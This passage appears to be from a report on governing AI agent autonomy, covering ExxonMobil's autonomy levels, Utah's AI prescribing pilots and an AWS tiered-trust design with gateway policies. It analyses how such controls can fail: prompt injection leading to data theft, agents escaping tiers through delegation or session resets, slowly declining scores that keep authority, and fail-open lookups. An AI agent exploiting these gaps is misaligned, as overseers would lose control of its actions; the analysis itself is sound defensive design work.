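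The ceiling makes sense for complicated jobs but is less convincing for simple ones. Feng and colleagues point out that a fairly weak agent can work autonomously on simple, well-defined tasks. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that help keep online services running, makes a similar point about controllers that carry out a single pre-approved repair but can't diagnose faults in general. A strict ceiling would keep such a controller at a low autonomy level even if it had done its one job reliably for years. ExxonMobil could reply that it doesn't regard most systems this simple as agents and can govern them as ordinary software.

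### Repairing drilling data

The first system maintains a data platform that collects readings from drilling sensors in real time. When someone asks it to "find and fix data gaps", a supervisor agent passes the request to a specialist agent that looks for gaps, then to another that reads the job logs to find the cause. The system then starts a repair job, such as a backfill, which loads or recalculates the missing past data.

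ExxonMobil rates this system C4 because it breaks a broad goal into steps and coordinates several agents to reach it. The system does not reach C5 because it doesn't continuously monitor itself or adapt. The company keeps each specialist's reasoning to three or four steps because language models become less reliable over longer chains.

The system nevertheless runs at A3, which ExxonMobil nicknames "eyes on". An unsupervised backfill can corrupt the data that later jobs depend on, lower its quality without any visible error, or waste a lot of computing power. For example, if a backfill writes Tuesday's pressure readings in the wrong unit, nothing crashes, but every report that uses those readings is wrong.

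At A3 the agents can search the data catalogue, compare the stored data with a trusted reference and read logs. They can also call the tools that start repairs, but a person approves consequential actions, monitors the results and can step in or reverse an action. ExxonMobil doesn't list which actions count as consequential. Its main example is backfills, and approving every backfill is a very different job from approving only the largest.

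The software also limits how many times an agent can repeat a loop and keeps an audit trail that nobody can alter. It passes the user's identity through the supervisor agent to the tool, so the tool can reject a request that the user couldn't make directly.

ExxonMobil places the system at A3, where it can act under supervision, partly because people can reverse its repairs. It rules out A4 because a bad backfill can do serious damage. These reasons are compatible because the team can delete the wrong pressure readings but can't take back a drilling decision that someone has already based on them. How reversible a repair is therefore depends on how soon someone notices the mistake, and a subtle error may go unnoticed for weeks.

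### Advising oil-field engineers

The second system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year, including job logs, inspection records and equipment drawings. Its supervisor agent sends each question to one of several specialist agents. They can query databases, search operating procedures, read drawings and pump charts, look for signs of failure, track sensor readings over time and calculate equipment sizes with physical simulations. The system can call all these tools itself but has no authority to act on equipment or production systems.

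ExxonMobil rates the system C3, with some signs of C4. The system plans queries and uses tools to answer a question a person has defined, but its supervisor agent follows a set workflow and doesn't break an open-ended goal into parts.

The system runs at A2, so it only advises, and people make and carry out every consequential decision. ExxonMobil gives two main reasons for not allowing A3. Nobody can check the system's advice against an independent record of the right answer, and physical mistakes, such as installing equipment of the wrong size deep in a well, are hard to undo. The right interpretation also often depends on engineers' experience, which the reports don't contain.

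The company argues that a mistake at A2 is only a bad recommendation, which an engineer can catch. This is the weakest part of its case, because the engineer doesn't know the right answer either. Fixed rules and physics checks can reject an impossible pump size, but probably not a plausible one that is wrong for the well. The World Economic Forum warns that even careful reviewers may not be able to judge an agent's more complex work. It recommends testing reviewers on cases with known answers. ExxonMobil could use old wells whose results are known.

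A company can also monitor how often reviewers override an agent and how quickly they respond, as Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, suggests in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). If engineers accepted nearly every recommendation within seconds, the adviser would in effect be making the decisions, even though its record still listed it as A2.

### What the two cases are evidence for

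The two deployments show that a large company can use the scales on real systems and reach decisions it can explain. ExxonMobil says they also demonstrate that its framework manages risk effectively, but it doesn't report how many backfills its supervisors rejected, how often the adviser was wrong, or whether either system had fewer accidents than it would have had at a higher level. It leaves the question of how consistently reviewers assign levels to future work.

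Zhao and colleagues grade evidence on a five-step scale, and a deployment account like this would reach the second-highest step at most. Evidence at that step "establishes that people use it, not that outcomes improved". The top step requires a controlled comparison in live operation, and none of the audited systems that had permission to change anything had reached it.

### How often reversibility would matter

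IMDA's framework helps explain why reversibility and autonomy should be considered together. It treats risk as a combination of how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. More autonomy makes an agent less predictable, so errors become more likely, and irreversible actions make each error more harmful. A company can therefore accept more autonomy where it can undo mistakes and require approval where it can't.

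Requiring approval for irreversible tool calls might not interrupt agents often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls by the company's customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though Claude's classifications may contain errors. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where developers can usually restore an earlier version. The share would be much higher for the shop's refund agent, which emails every customer.

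In the same study, people were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Complex tasks therefore got less supervision, although IMDA counts complexity among the factors that make errors more likely. Anthropic suggests one reason is that approving each step becomes harder as the number of steps grows.

### Why ExxonMobil rates a group as a whole

ExxonMobil rates the data-repair system C4, although each of its specialists is only C3, because the group can find a gap, explain it and repair it, which no specialist can do alone. ARC gives a system the highest risk tier among its agents. If ExxonMobil assigned capability levels the same way, the group would be C3 and its ceiling would be A3. The oil-field adviser also consists of several agents but stays at C3, because each question goes to one specialist and nobody chains their work together.

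Testing each agent alone can also miss risks that arise from how agents interact. IMDA gives the example of a support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly and a revenue agent that blocks refunds above a limit. Both could pass their own tests and still leave a customer with a promised refund that the company doesn't pay. The World Economic Forum warns that a system can break policy even if every part is certified, and it treats a group of agents as one system for authorisation.

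Agents in a group with a single level may still need different tools. In the data-repair system, the specialist that reads logs has no obvious need to start a backfill. The World Economic Forum adds the rule that when one agent calls another, the second may do only what both have permission to do. Under this rule, if the supervisor agent doesn't have permission to start backfills, it can't start one through a specialist that does.

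### Moving between levels

Because the two ratings are separate, ExxonMobil can change a system's permission without reassessing its capability. The company says the data-repair system could also run at A2, where it would find gaps and recommend repairs for people to carry out. ExxonMobil could start there, move up to A3 once it had better ways to undo repairs and more confidence in the system, and move back down if conditions changed, while the system stayed at C4 throughout. People make these decisions, whereas some other designs promote and demote agents automatically.

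Anthropic's figures show something similar among people who use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often to correct it, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. These were individuals' choices, though, and a company deciding about a shared data platform has more people to protect.

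ExxonMobil's capability levels partly depend on tools, which limits how far capability can be separated from permission. A C3 system can call tools and take actions, and the data-repair system is C4 partly because it can carry a job through to the repair. If the company moved that system to A2 and removed the repair tool, its C4 rating would describe what it could do if the tool were restored. This is harmless as long as the assessors have already considered the tool. If ExxonMobil added a tool that adjusted drilling equipment, or replaced the underlying model, it would need to reassess the system's capability.

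### From a level to a tool grant

On ExxonMobil's scale, an agent at a higher level may not need all the tools of the level below. An A1 agent carries out tasks on request, so it may need a tool that changes something, while an A2 agent, at the higher level, only advises. If the shop had an A1 agent that cancelled orders when an employee told it to and an A2 agent that advised on disputed orders, only the A1 agent would need the cancellation tool.

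Zhao and colleagues use a scale that follows access more closely.

| Level | What the system may do |
|---|---|
| L0 | Score or rank data that someone supplies |
| L1 | Retrieve information and recommend |
| L2 | Choose its own queries, with read access only |
| L3 | Prepare changes, or make them after a person approves |
| L4 | Make reversible changes of kinds that people have approved in advance |

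A useful first rule would be for a gateway to refuse all changes by agents below L3. On this scale the oil-field adviser would probably be L2 and the data-repair system L3. That would make the data-repair system unusual, because only two of the 22 systems that Zhao and colleagues audited could make changes. Of the rest, 14 only advised and six investigated with read access. But L3 doesn't specify which changes an agent may make, so the gateway still needs a list of tools.

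ExxonMobil also assigns its levels to whole applications, even though one application may use tools with very different risks. The company expects that parts of the oil-field adviser could later move to A3 one at a time, as checks improve for particular reversible tasks. A single level on the adviser's card would then no longer describe all of its parts.

Dayos, a Singapore company that sells automation software, already sets different autonomy levels within one agent. According to a case study in IMDA's framework, the company scores each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step.

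| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve them after the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample later |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 10% | Security changes, permission changes | Nothing |

This is much closer to what a gateway needs, but the categories can overlap. Granting an access request usually changes someone's permissions, so the same request might belong in the first row or the last. The agent classifies each request itself, and a mistake could give it more freedom than Dayos intended. Attaching the limit to the tool would be safer, because any call that changes permissions would then fail however the agent had labelled the request. The case study reports annual licence savings of $121,000 but no error rates.

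The Model Context Protocol (2026) already defines four labels for individual tools, which indicate whether a tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe and whether the tool reaches outside systems. If a label is missing, the software should assume the riskier answer. But a label is only a hint from whoever supplies the tool, and a dishonest supplier can label a file-deleting tool as read-only. None of the four labels directly covers whether an action can be reversed. Sending an email, for example, destroys nothing, but the sender can't reliably take it back.

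A tool's risk also depends on what else the agent can use. The Model Context Protocol post warns that prompt injection can lead to data theft when an agent can read private data, see text from untrusted sources and send information out. The shop's refund agent can do all three. Lowering its autonomy level would help only if an employee read every email before it was sent. The shop could instead restrict the email tool to the address on the order under review, which would stop a hidden instruction from sending one customer's details to a stranger.

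## Prescribing by AI in Utah: less supervision, the same drug list

ExxonMobil's reviewers use their judgement to decide when a system may act more freely. In Utah, the state and companies whose AI systems prescribe medicine agree beforehand on the conditions for giving those systems more freedom. On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York start-up, began a one-year pilot there in which its AI issues new prescriptions for acne. Doctors check less of the AI's work as it treats more patients, but the list of drugs it can prescribe stays the same.

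Prescribing normally requires a professional licence. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office can relax a state rule for one company and one described product, initially for up to 12 months, if the agency that enforces the rule also signs. For Nolla, that agency is the state's Division of Professional Licensing.

### From a face scan to a prescription

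The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). A patient verifies her identity, answers questions about her health and scans her face from five angles. The app scores how severe her acne is, and within about 15 minutes it produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. She then checks in every week, and a clinician takes over if the treatment isn't working.

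The AI may prescribe only low-risk treatments that go on the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It can't order hormonal pills or isotretinoin, a powerful oral acne drug. Fixed rules, which the office calls hard stops, block or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne.

ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) quotes Nolla's description of the three stages, which largely matches the state's.

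| Stage | Patients | Minimum length | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | 4 weeks | Two doctors independently approve every prescription before it goes out |
| 2 | Up to 500 | 8 weeks | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | None given | A sample of at least 10% each month, plus every escalation and side effect |

To advance, Nolla needs written approval from the state, 95% agreement between the AI and the doctors, no missed hard stops and no serious adverse events. The first two stages must last at least 12 weeks in total, so the third can't begin before 28 December.

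The sizes of the first two stages are unclear. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the second stage as covering roughly the next 500 patients, which would end it at patient 600. The state's FAQ says a pilot must perform well "across hundreds of cases" before it leaves the first stage, which seems to conflict with a first stage of 100 patients.

### Autonomy and scope as separate settings

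The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes the rules only for the services in Nolla's proposal, and any change to the proposal needs a written amendment signed by all parties. Passing a stage therefore does not add drugs to the list. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told KSL that he hopes to treat patients as young as 13 and that the company is exploring birth control. Each of these would need a separate decision, even if the AI treats acne in adults well.

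In a registry, the tool grant is permission to send a pharmacy a prescription for a listed drug. It stays fixed as the AI's autonomy rises, whereas some other designs give an agent more tools as it earns trust. Utah's approach uses the evidence well, because a clean record with skin creams is a reason to check skin creams less often but is little help in predicting how the AI would handle isotretinoin. The short list also limits the harm one bad prescription can do once no doctor reviews it first, though the number of bad prescriptions will still grow with the number of patients.

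The AI's autonomy changes only between stages 1 and 2, when it stops waiting for approval. Between stages 2 and 3 it does the same work, but doctors review less of it. A card should therefore record how much of an agent's work people review afterwards, separately from what they approve beforehand. An autonomy level alone wouldn't show the difference. The AI hands severe cases to a clinician at every stage, so all three stages could count as level 4 (approver) on the scale from Feng and colleagues.

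### The renewal pilots

Utah's earlier pilots let AI renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Doctronic's pilot began in January 2026 under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title. Its AI can't start a treatment or change a dose. Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, and TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* describes the terms.

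| | Doctronic (original terms) | Legion Health | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewals | Renewals | Diagnosis and new prescriptions |
| Drugs | About 190, for many conditions | Psychiatric maintenance drugs | A few skin treatments |
| Doctors approve first | 250 patients | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| Doctors review afterwards | Next 1,000 | Next 1,000 | Up to 500 |
| Later checks | 5–10% a month | Samples, and audits after incidents | At least 10% a month |
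| Agreement needed to advance | Measured, but no figure set | Over 98%, then 99% | 95% |

Nolla's AI has the harder job because it diagnoses the patient, yet it can advance after fewer cases and with more disagreement. The drug list partly justifies this, since prescribing an unsuitable cream will usually do less damage than renewing a blood thinner for someone with a bleeding ulcer. The threshold may also be lower because doctors could reasonably choose different creams for the same patient.

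The state has since changed Doctronic's terms. Originally, all the drugs would have moved to the second phase together after 250 cases. With about 190 drugs, that is an average of 1.3 cases each, so the AI could have started renewing some drugs unsupervised before a doctor had checked any of its decisions about them. Now each group of medications advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within the group, if the office approves.

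This is much better, but a group can still hide differences between drugs. Doctronic's drug list puts aspirin in the same class as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. If the groups follow those classes, 250 renewals that were mostly for aspirin could count towards all three drugs.

### What an error-free record shows

Suppose the AI makes a mistake in a fraction p of cases, and the cases are independent. The chance that one case goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that n cases in a row go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which a clean run that long would have a probability of only 5%:

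(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 100 clean cases the bound is about 3%, and after 500 about 0.6%. (Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer.) So an AI that gets one prescription in 34 wrong could still get through the first stage without an error.

Nolla's AI could also pass its first stage at 95% agreement, with doctors disagreeing with 5 of the first 100 prescriptions. The same kind of calculation then gives an upper bound of about 10% on the disagreement rate. The rule on hard stops allows no misses, but only patients who should trigger a hard stop test it. If 10 of the first 100 patients were in that group and the AI stopped all 10, the upper bound on its miss rate would still be 26%.

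The formula also assumes that doctors notice every mistake. If they catch 80% of them, the bound after 100 clean cases rises from 3% to 3.7%. A second doctor helps, but if both doctors work from the same photos and answers as the AI, all three could miss a pregnancy that the patient doesn't mention.

The cases are probably not independent either. If the AI misjudges acne on dark skin, it will probably do so repeatedly, and 100 early patients might never reveal the problem if most of them have light skin. Early cases are also a good guide to later ones only if the two are similar. If Nolla replaced the model after patient 300, the first 300 cases would be much weaker evidence about the new model. People who want to trick the system may also arrive later, once they know that no doctor will review their case first. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI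 Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, outside testers found possible weaknesses in Doctronic's system when users deliberately tried to manipulate it, but the office thinks the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely.

Even if all these assumptions hold, 500 patients are too few to reveal rare harm. If 1 patient in 1,000 has a serious reaction, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 500 will. Bringing the upper bound down to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 cases with no serious reaction.

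Delayed harm is even harder to detect. A patient who joins at the end of the first stage may be only days into her treatment when the state decides whether the AI can advance. Another may become pregnant three months after the AI correctly found her eligible. The weekly check-ins could catch both problems, but only if patients answer.

The monthly sample in stage 3 is a weak substitute for full review. If the AI writes 10 bad prescriptions in a month and doctors check a random 10% of cases, there is about a 35% chance that they see none of the 10. The state therefore depends heavily on the other rule, that a doctor reviews every escalation and side effect.

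### Who can stop a pilot

The office can end an agreement at any time and for any reason. After a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, and doctors go back to approving every prescription. A pilot that misses a benchmark just stays at its current stage. Patients can ask for a human doctor at any point, and in the renewal pilots a pharmacist can send any AI-generated refill to a doctor.

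The state can shorten Doctronic's drug list without changing supervision. It has removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, an ingredient in headache medicines.

The state's medical licensing board has no power to stop a pilot. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), which described the board's role as advisory.

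### Results so far

About three months into Doctronic's pilot, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Where doctors disagreed with the AI, Doctronic's own analysis rated the risk from none to "minor-to-moderate". The office said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it planned to measure most of them in later phases.

Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that doctors were still reviewing every refill in July, six months after launch. Zach Boyd, who runs the office, told Perrone that the AI had been too cautious and often passed uncontroversial cases to doctors. This caution is reassuring about safety, but it also means the AI's record covers mainly the easier cases.

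The main pre-launch evidence for Nolla is Fadul's statement that the company tested more than 10,000 cases. That is far more than the pilot's first two stages will provide, but the number alone doesn't show how often the AI was right or who checked its work.

### Doctors' objections and the state's replies

The board objected in its letter that Doctronic's AI would authorise refills without the necessary clinical oversight. The state replied that a doctor was reviewing every refill, so there was no need to suspend the pilot. This answers the objection only for the first phase, and the pilot is meant to move beyond that phase. For the later phases, the state pointed to its benchmarks, the sampling and the AI's questions about side effects, allergies and other drugs.

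Alan Smith, a family doctor who heads the board, told Perrone that when he sees patients after six months, their circumstances have often changed, so an old prescription may no longer be suitable. He also said board members learned of the pilot from the news. The office has since consulted a working group from the board on new proposals, and Boyd told KSL that board members helped develop Nolla's pilot.

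Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that Utah should have demanded data on refills before Doctronic launched. Doctronic's main study compared its AI with doctors on 500 telehealth consultations, and the top diagnoses matched in 81% of them. Company scientists wrote the study, and it tested diagnosis, which the pilot doesn't let the AI do. Utah has partly accepted the point, since outside evaluators will now vet new proposals before approval.

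Federal regulators have mostly stayed out of the dispute. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told Perrone that it had not authorised any AI chatbots, and Doctronic wouldn't say whether it had asked for permission. The company regards its service as medical practice, which states regulate. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI, attributes much of the resistance to doctors' fears for their income. Those fears may explain some of the resistance, but they don't address Smith's point about blood thinners or Bressman's about data.

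Critics have also asked who is accountable when the AI gets a prescription wrong. The office replies that every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name, that companies must have insurance or insure themselves, that patients can still sue, and that the licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched". But in Doctronic's agreement, the licensing division promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, as long as the doctor doesn't deal directly with the patient or another provider. An identity card could truthfully list that doctor as the person responsible, even though the regulator has agreed not to discipline the doctor for that role alone.

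## Earned tiers and tool access in an Amazon design

As Nolla's AI builds up a record in Utah, doctors check less of its work, but its list of drugs stays the same. In August 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, published *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a design in which an agent with a good record gets both more tools and less supervision. If its record gets worse, it loses the extra tools and gets more supervision again.

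AWS argues that most teams give agents either full access, which is risky because agents fail unpredictably, or read-only access, which wastes most of what an agent could do. The design also covers how software turns a tier into permission to call a particular tool, which ARC and ExxonMobil leave open.

### Five measures and four tiers

Software scores each agent from 0 to 100 on five measures over its last 50 actions. The last column below gives invented examples of failures by the shop's refund agent.

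| Measure | Weight | What it covers | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25% | Completing tasks correctly | Refunds the wrong order |
| Safety | 20% | Staying within boundaries and permitted tools, detecting hostile content | Obeys an instruction hidden in a complaint |
| Consistency | 20% | Using tools in the usual pattern | Looks up 40 orders for one complaint |
| Compliance | 20% | Reasoning before acting, keeping to guardrails | Pays without giving a reason |
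| Efficiency | 15% | Avoiding retries and waste | Asks the courier about one parcel six times |

The weighted average of the five determines the tier. If the refund agent makes four tool calls per complaint, 50 actions cover only 12 or 13 complaints, which a busy shop might receive in one morning.

| Tier | Score to enter | Score to stay | What the agent may do | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
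| T1, Probation | None | 0 | Read and list, with two tools visible | Looks up orders and tracks parcels |
| T2, Supervised | 46 | 41 | Also write; a person approves high-risk actions | Emails customers, and pays refunds that an employee approves |
| T3, Trusted | 76 | 71 | Execute and modify; reviewers see anomalies | Pays refunds alone; an employee looks at odd ones |
| T4, Autonomous | 96 | 91 | Everything, with audits only afterwards | Uses every tool; employees read the log |

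Every new agent starts at T1, however well it did in tests. To move up, it must keep its score above the entry threshold for a whole 50-action window. It moves down as soon as its score drops below the range for its tier, its safety score falls below a separate minimum, or the software detects an injected instruction. AWS doesn't specify whether a safety failure moves the agent down one tier or all the way back to T1.

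The five-point gap between the score needed to enter a tier and the score needed to stay in it prevents an agent near a boundary from gaining and losing tools every few minutes. If the refund agent's score wavers between 72 and 75, the agent stays in its current tier, whether that is T2 or T3. Because the score alone doesn't determine which tools the agent has, its card has to record the tier as well.

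### What the total can hide

An agent that scores zero for safety and 100 on everything else has a total of 80, because safety carries a fifth of the weight. T3 requires only 76, so if the total alone decided the tier, the shop would let this agent pay refunds unsupervised. The separate minimum for safety is there to prevent this.

| Scores | Total | Highest tier it can enter | Highest tier it can stay in |
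|---|---|---|---|
| Safety 0, the rest 100 | 80 | T3 | T3 |
| Accuracy 0, the rest 100 | 75 | T2 | T3 |
| Safety 80, the rest 100 | 96 | T4 | T4 |
| Safety 70, the rest 100 | 94 | T3 | T4 |

(The table ignores the minimum for safety, because AWS doesn't give its value.)

Accuracy has no such minimum. An agent already in T3 could get every task wrong and stay there with a total of 75 if it worked safely, consistently and efficiently and recorded its reasons. Few real agents would show this pattern, but an organization that copies the design should probably add a minimum for accuracy too.

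*AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, instead caps an agent's total score at 30 if it scores below 30 out of 100 on security, tool faithfulness or execution integrity. On the Amazon scale, that total would put the agent in T1.

The last two rows of the table matter because operators' rejections of an agent's proposals limit its safety score. A 30% rejection rate caps safety at 70. At 20%, safety can reach 80 and the total can reach 96, exactly the score needed to enter T4. Operators could therefore reject one proposal in five and the agent could still be promoted to a tier where nobody checks its actions beforehand, unless the minimum safety score is above 80.

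The percentage's denominator is unclear. Suppose the refund agent takes 50 actions, and an employee reviews 10 and rejects 2. The 2 rejections are 20% of the reviewed actions but only 4% of all actions, and the 4% figure would allow a total of 99.2. At T4 the cap presumably stops working, because no one is there to reject a proposal.

### From a tier to a tool grant

The agent's tool calls go through two sets of checks. The first runs inside the agent's own software and looks for known injection phrases, passwords in the inputs, and unusual or destructive calls. These checks are quick but can easily miss things, so the design relies on a second set at the gateway, outside the agent.

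The gateway's rules are written in Cedar, an open-source language for access policies that AWS developed. Each rule either permits or forbids a kind of call. Cedar denies a call if no rule matches it. It also denies a call if any "forbid" rule matches, regardless of the order of the rules or how many "permit" rules also match.

While refund-agent-07 is on probation, the shop could keep this rule at its gateway:

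```
forbid (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Refunds___pay_refund",
  resource
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("agent_id") &&
  principal.getTag("agent_id") == "refund-agent-07"
};
```

The "principal" is the caller, and the tag comes from the caller's token. The rule blocks the refund tool whenever the token identifies the caller as refund-agent-07. The language model can't change the token, so the rule still blocks the tool even if a complaint persuades the model to try a refund.

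When the agent earns the right to pay refunds, the tier software deletes this rule. Cedar still denies access by default, so the shop also needs a "permit" rule for the refund tool, which can include the $100 ceiling. The tier then determines whether the agent can use the tool, and the limits in the permit rule stay the same at every tier.

The tier also affects which tools are listed for the agent. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that when an agent requests a list of tools, the gateway leaves out any that the rules would always deny. During probation, the refund tool is missing from the list, so the model is unlikely to call it. After promotion, the tool appears because a $45 refund could succeed. A $450 refund would still fail, since the gateway also checks each call with its actual inputs.

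Rules that look sensible separately can conflict. In one of AWS's examples, a company permits refunds under $100 for gold customers and forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Because a forbid rule overrides a permit rule, gold customers get no refunds. Cedar's analysis software can find such conflicts before the rules take effect. This check becomes more useful when tiers add and remove rules automatically.

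However, the gateway's rules cover only tools, according to AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*. The gateway always allows requests for what the Model Context Protocol calls resources, such as files that a server offers for reading. If the shop published customer records as resources, an agent on probation could read all of them.

### Limits that depend on earlier calls

Cedar evaluates each call by itself. An agent with a $100 ceiling could pay 200 refunds of $99, and Cedar would allow every one. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an extension that AWS released to cover sequences of calls. A Dogwood rule could cap the refund agent's total for the day, or allow a refund only if an employee approved the same order within the past hour. The second rule could enforce the approvals that T2 requires,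 which Cedar can't do alone.

A cap on total transfers can fail if the rule counts only completed ones. If an agent sends three transfers of $2,000 at once under a $5,000 cap, the rule finds no completed transfers and lets all three through. A rule that adds up requests blocks the third. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that an agent's software could also reset its total by starting a new session, because the history covers only one session and the caller chooses when a new one starts. Dogwood's rules about history also lack the automatic analysis that finds conflicts in Cedar policies.

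### Delegated work

To keep an agent from getting around its tier by asking a more trusted agent for help, the design gives delegated work the lowest tier in the chain. If the refund agent is at T2 and asks an order agent at T4 to cancel a customer's order, the cancellation counts as a T2 action and waits for an employee if it is high-risk. The rule also applies when a T4 agent hands work to one on probation.

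A company that holds agents working together to the lowest tier among them also needs the World Economic Forum's rule that when one agent asks another to act, the second may do only what both have permission to do. Suppose the refund agent and a purchasing agent are both at T3. Under the lowest-tier rule alone, the refund agent could ask the purchasing agent to change a supplier's bank details, which has nothing to do with refunds. The Forum's rule would block this request.

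It also needs a tier for every agent in the chain, but the shop's registry has none for the courier's agent. The cautious choice would be to treat that agent as T1, though it could then only read for the shop.

### Releases and the emergency stop

Each time a developer changes the agent's prompt, configuration or tool definitions, a release test runs the new version outside live service. The test includes cases with hidden instructions and attempts to extract data, and one unauthorised tool call in any of these cases blocks the release. A version that passes becomes the last known stable version, and the system returns to it when a later version's safety score falls too low.

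A provider can change a model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's classifiers, without any change by the shop that would trigger a release test. Going back to an older prompt might not help. The design partly covers this by mixing invented cases with known answers into live traffic. The software checks whether the agent calls the expected tools in the expected order, so it could detect that refund-agent-07 had started paying refunds before checking the delivery record.

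AWS doesn't say whether a new version of an agent keeps the old version's tier. If it does, the shop could swap in a different model and the agent would keep the access its predecessor earned. Going back to T1 after every prompt edit would be tedious, but a new model seems like a good reason to do it.

In an emergency, an operator adds a rule that forbids everything, and the gateway usually starts refusing calls within seconds. AWS's *Common policy patterns* notes that this rule stops every tool call on the gateway, so if all the shop's agents share a gateway, they all stop. To stop only the refund agent, the shop could use the example rule above with no tool named. Either way, someone has to deal with half-finished cases, such as a customer who has received a refund but no email. The system records the state before each action, which helps staff restore a changed address but not recall an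 email. Resources would presumably stay readable, since the rules don't cover them.

### How quickly the tiers respond

Demotion is immediate once the score crosses a threshold, but the score itself can fall slowly. Suppose a T4 agent has 100 on everything and then starts getting every task wrong. If each of the 50 actions counts equally, every mistake lowers the total by half a point. The agent keeps its tier through 18 wrong actions and drops to T3 on the nineteenth. It then stays at T3 because its total never falls below 75.

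The safety score works the same way unless the software detects an injected instruction. If the minimum were 70, an agent with a perfect safety score would fall below it only after 16 of its last 50 actions were completely unsafe. A shorter window would react faster but would also demote more agents because of bad luck.

In *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026) simulated a rule that also promotes agents slowly and demotes them quickly. An agent rises one level after three good scores in a row and drops at once if its score falls sharply in a single step. They used 100 simulated histories with a 20-step period of trouble to compare this rule with one that waits for three observations before either promoting or demoting an agent.

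The fast rule cut the agent's authority in the same step as a sudden drop in its score, two steps sooner than the slower rule. It almost never reacted when the same decline was spread over 5 to 20 steps, because no single drop was large enough to trigger it. In those cases, the agent had more authority than its score supported for 16 to 19 of the 20 steps, compared with about 10 under the slower rule.

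The Amazon design should avoid the worst of this, since it demotes an agent whose total falls below the range for its tier, however gradually. But the simulation suggests that relying on the fast triggers is risky, because a model that becomes slightly easier to deceive every week may never fail dramatically enough to set them off.

*AGENTCAP* (2026) weights recent anomalies much more heavily. Each anomaly removes 30% of an agent's trust score, and an agent that starts at 0.8 loses write access after two in a row and all access after three. Each normal action closes only 1% of the gap to a perfect score, so after two anomalies the agent would need 111 normal actions to return to 0.8. How much stricter this is depends on the settings. Across 23 combinations, agents lost all access after 1 to 10 anomalies.

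Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), a draft specification, also sorts agents into tiers, using a score from 0 to 1,000 based on five weighted measures. New agents start at 500, in the middle tier, whereas Amazon's start with almost no trust. By default, a score falls by two points an hour when there are no positive signals, so an agent at 600 that sits idle for a 60-hour weekend drops to 480, one tier lower. A parent agent can cap the score of an agent it delegates to, which serves much the same purpose as the lowest-tier rule. The specification requires trust checks to fail closed, meaning that they deny access when something goes wrong. But if the system can't find an agent's score, it returns 500, which is also the default threshold for allowing actions. A database error could therefore restore access to an agent whose score had fallen to 250.

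### What an agent proves by reading

AWS publishes no results for its design, such as how many agents have used it, how many lost a tier, or whether agents using it caused less harm than agents with fixed permissions. It also doesn't explain the weights and thresholds, which it offers as a starting template for one agent.

The first promotion is the weakest step. An agent on probation only reads, so its record shows only how well it reads. By the formula used for Utah's pilots, even 50 error-free lookups are compatible with an error rate as high as about 5.8%. Finding the right order also takes little of the judgement needed to decide whether a cracked lamp deserves a refund. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) makes the general point that an agent with a high overall reputation may still not be trustworthy enough for a particular high-stakes task.

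T2 helps, because a person approves the first risky actions. The shop could get useful evidence even earlier by having the agent draft refund decisions during probation without paying them, and comparing its decisions with those of employees. That would test it on the job it is about to get, as Utah's pilots do. (Some other schemes require specific proof for each tier in place of a general score.)

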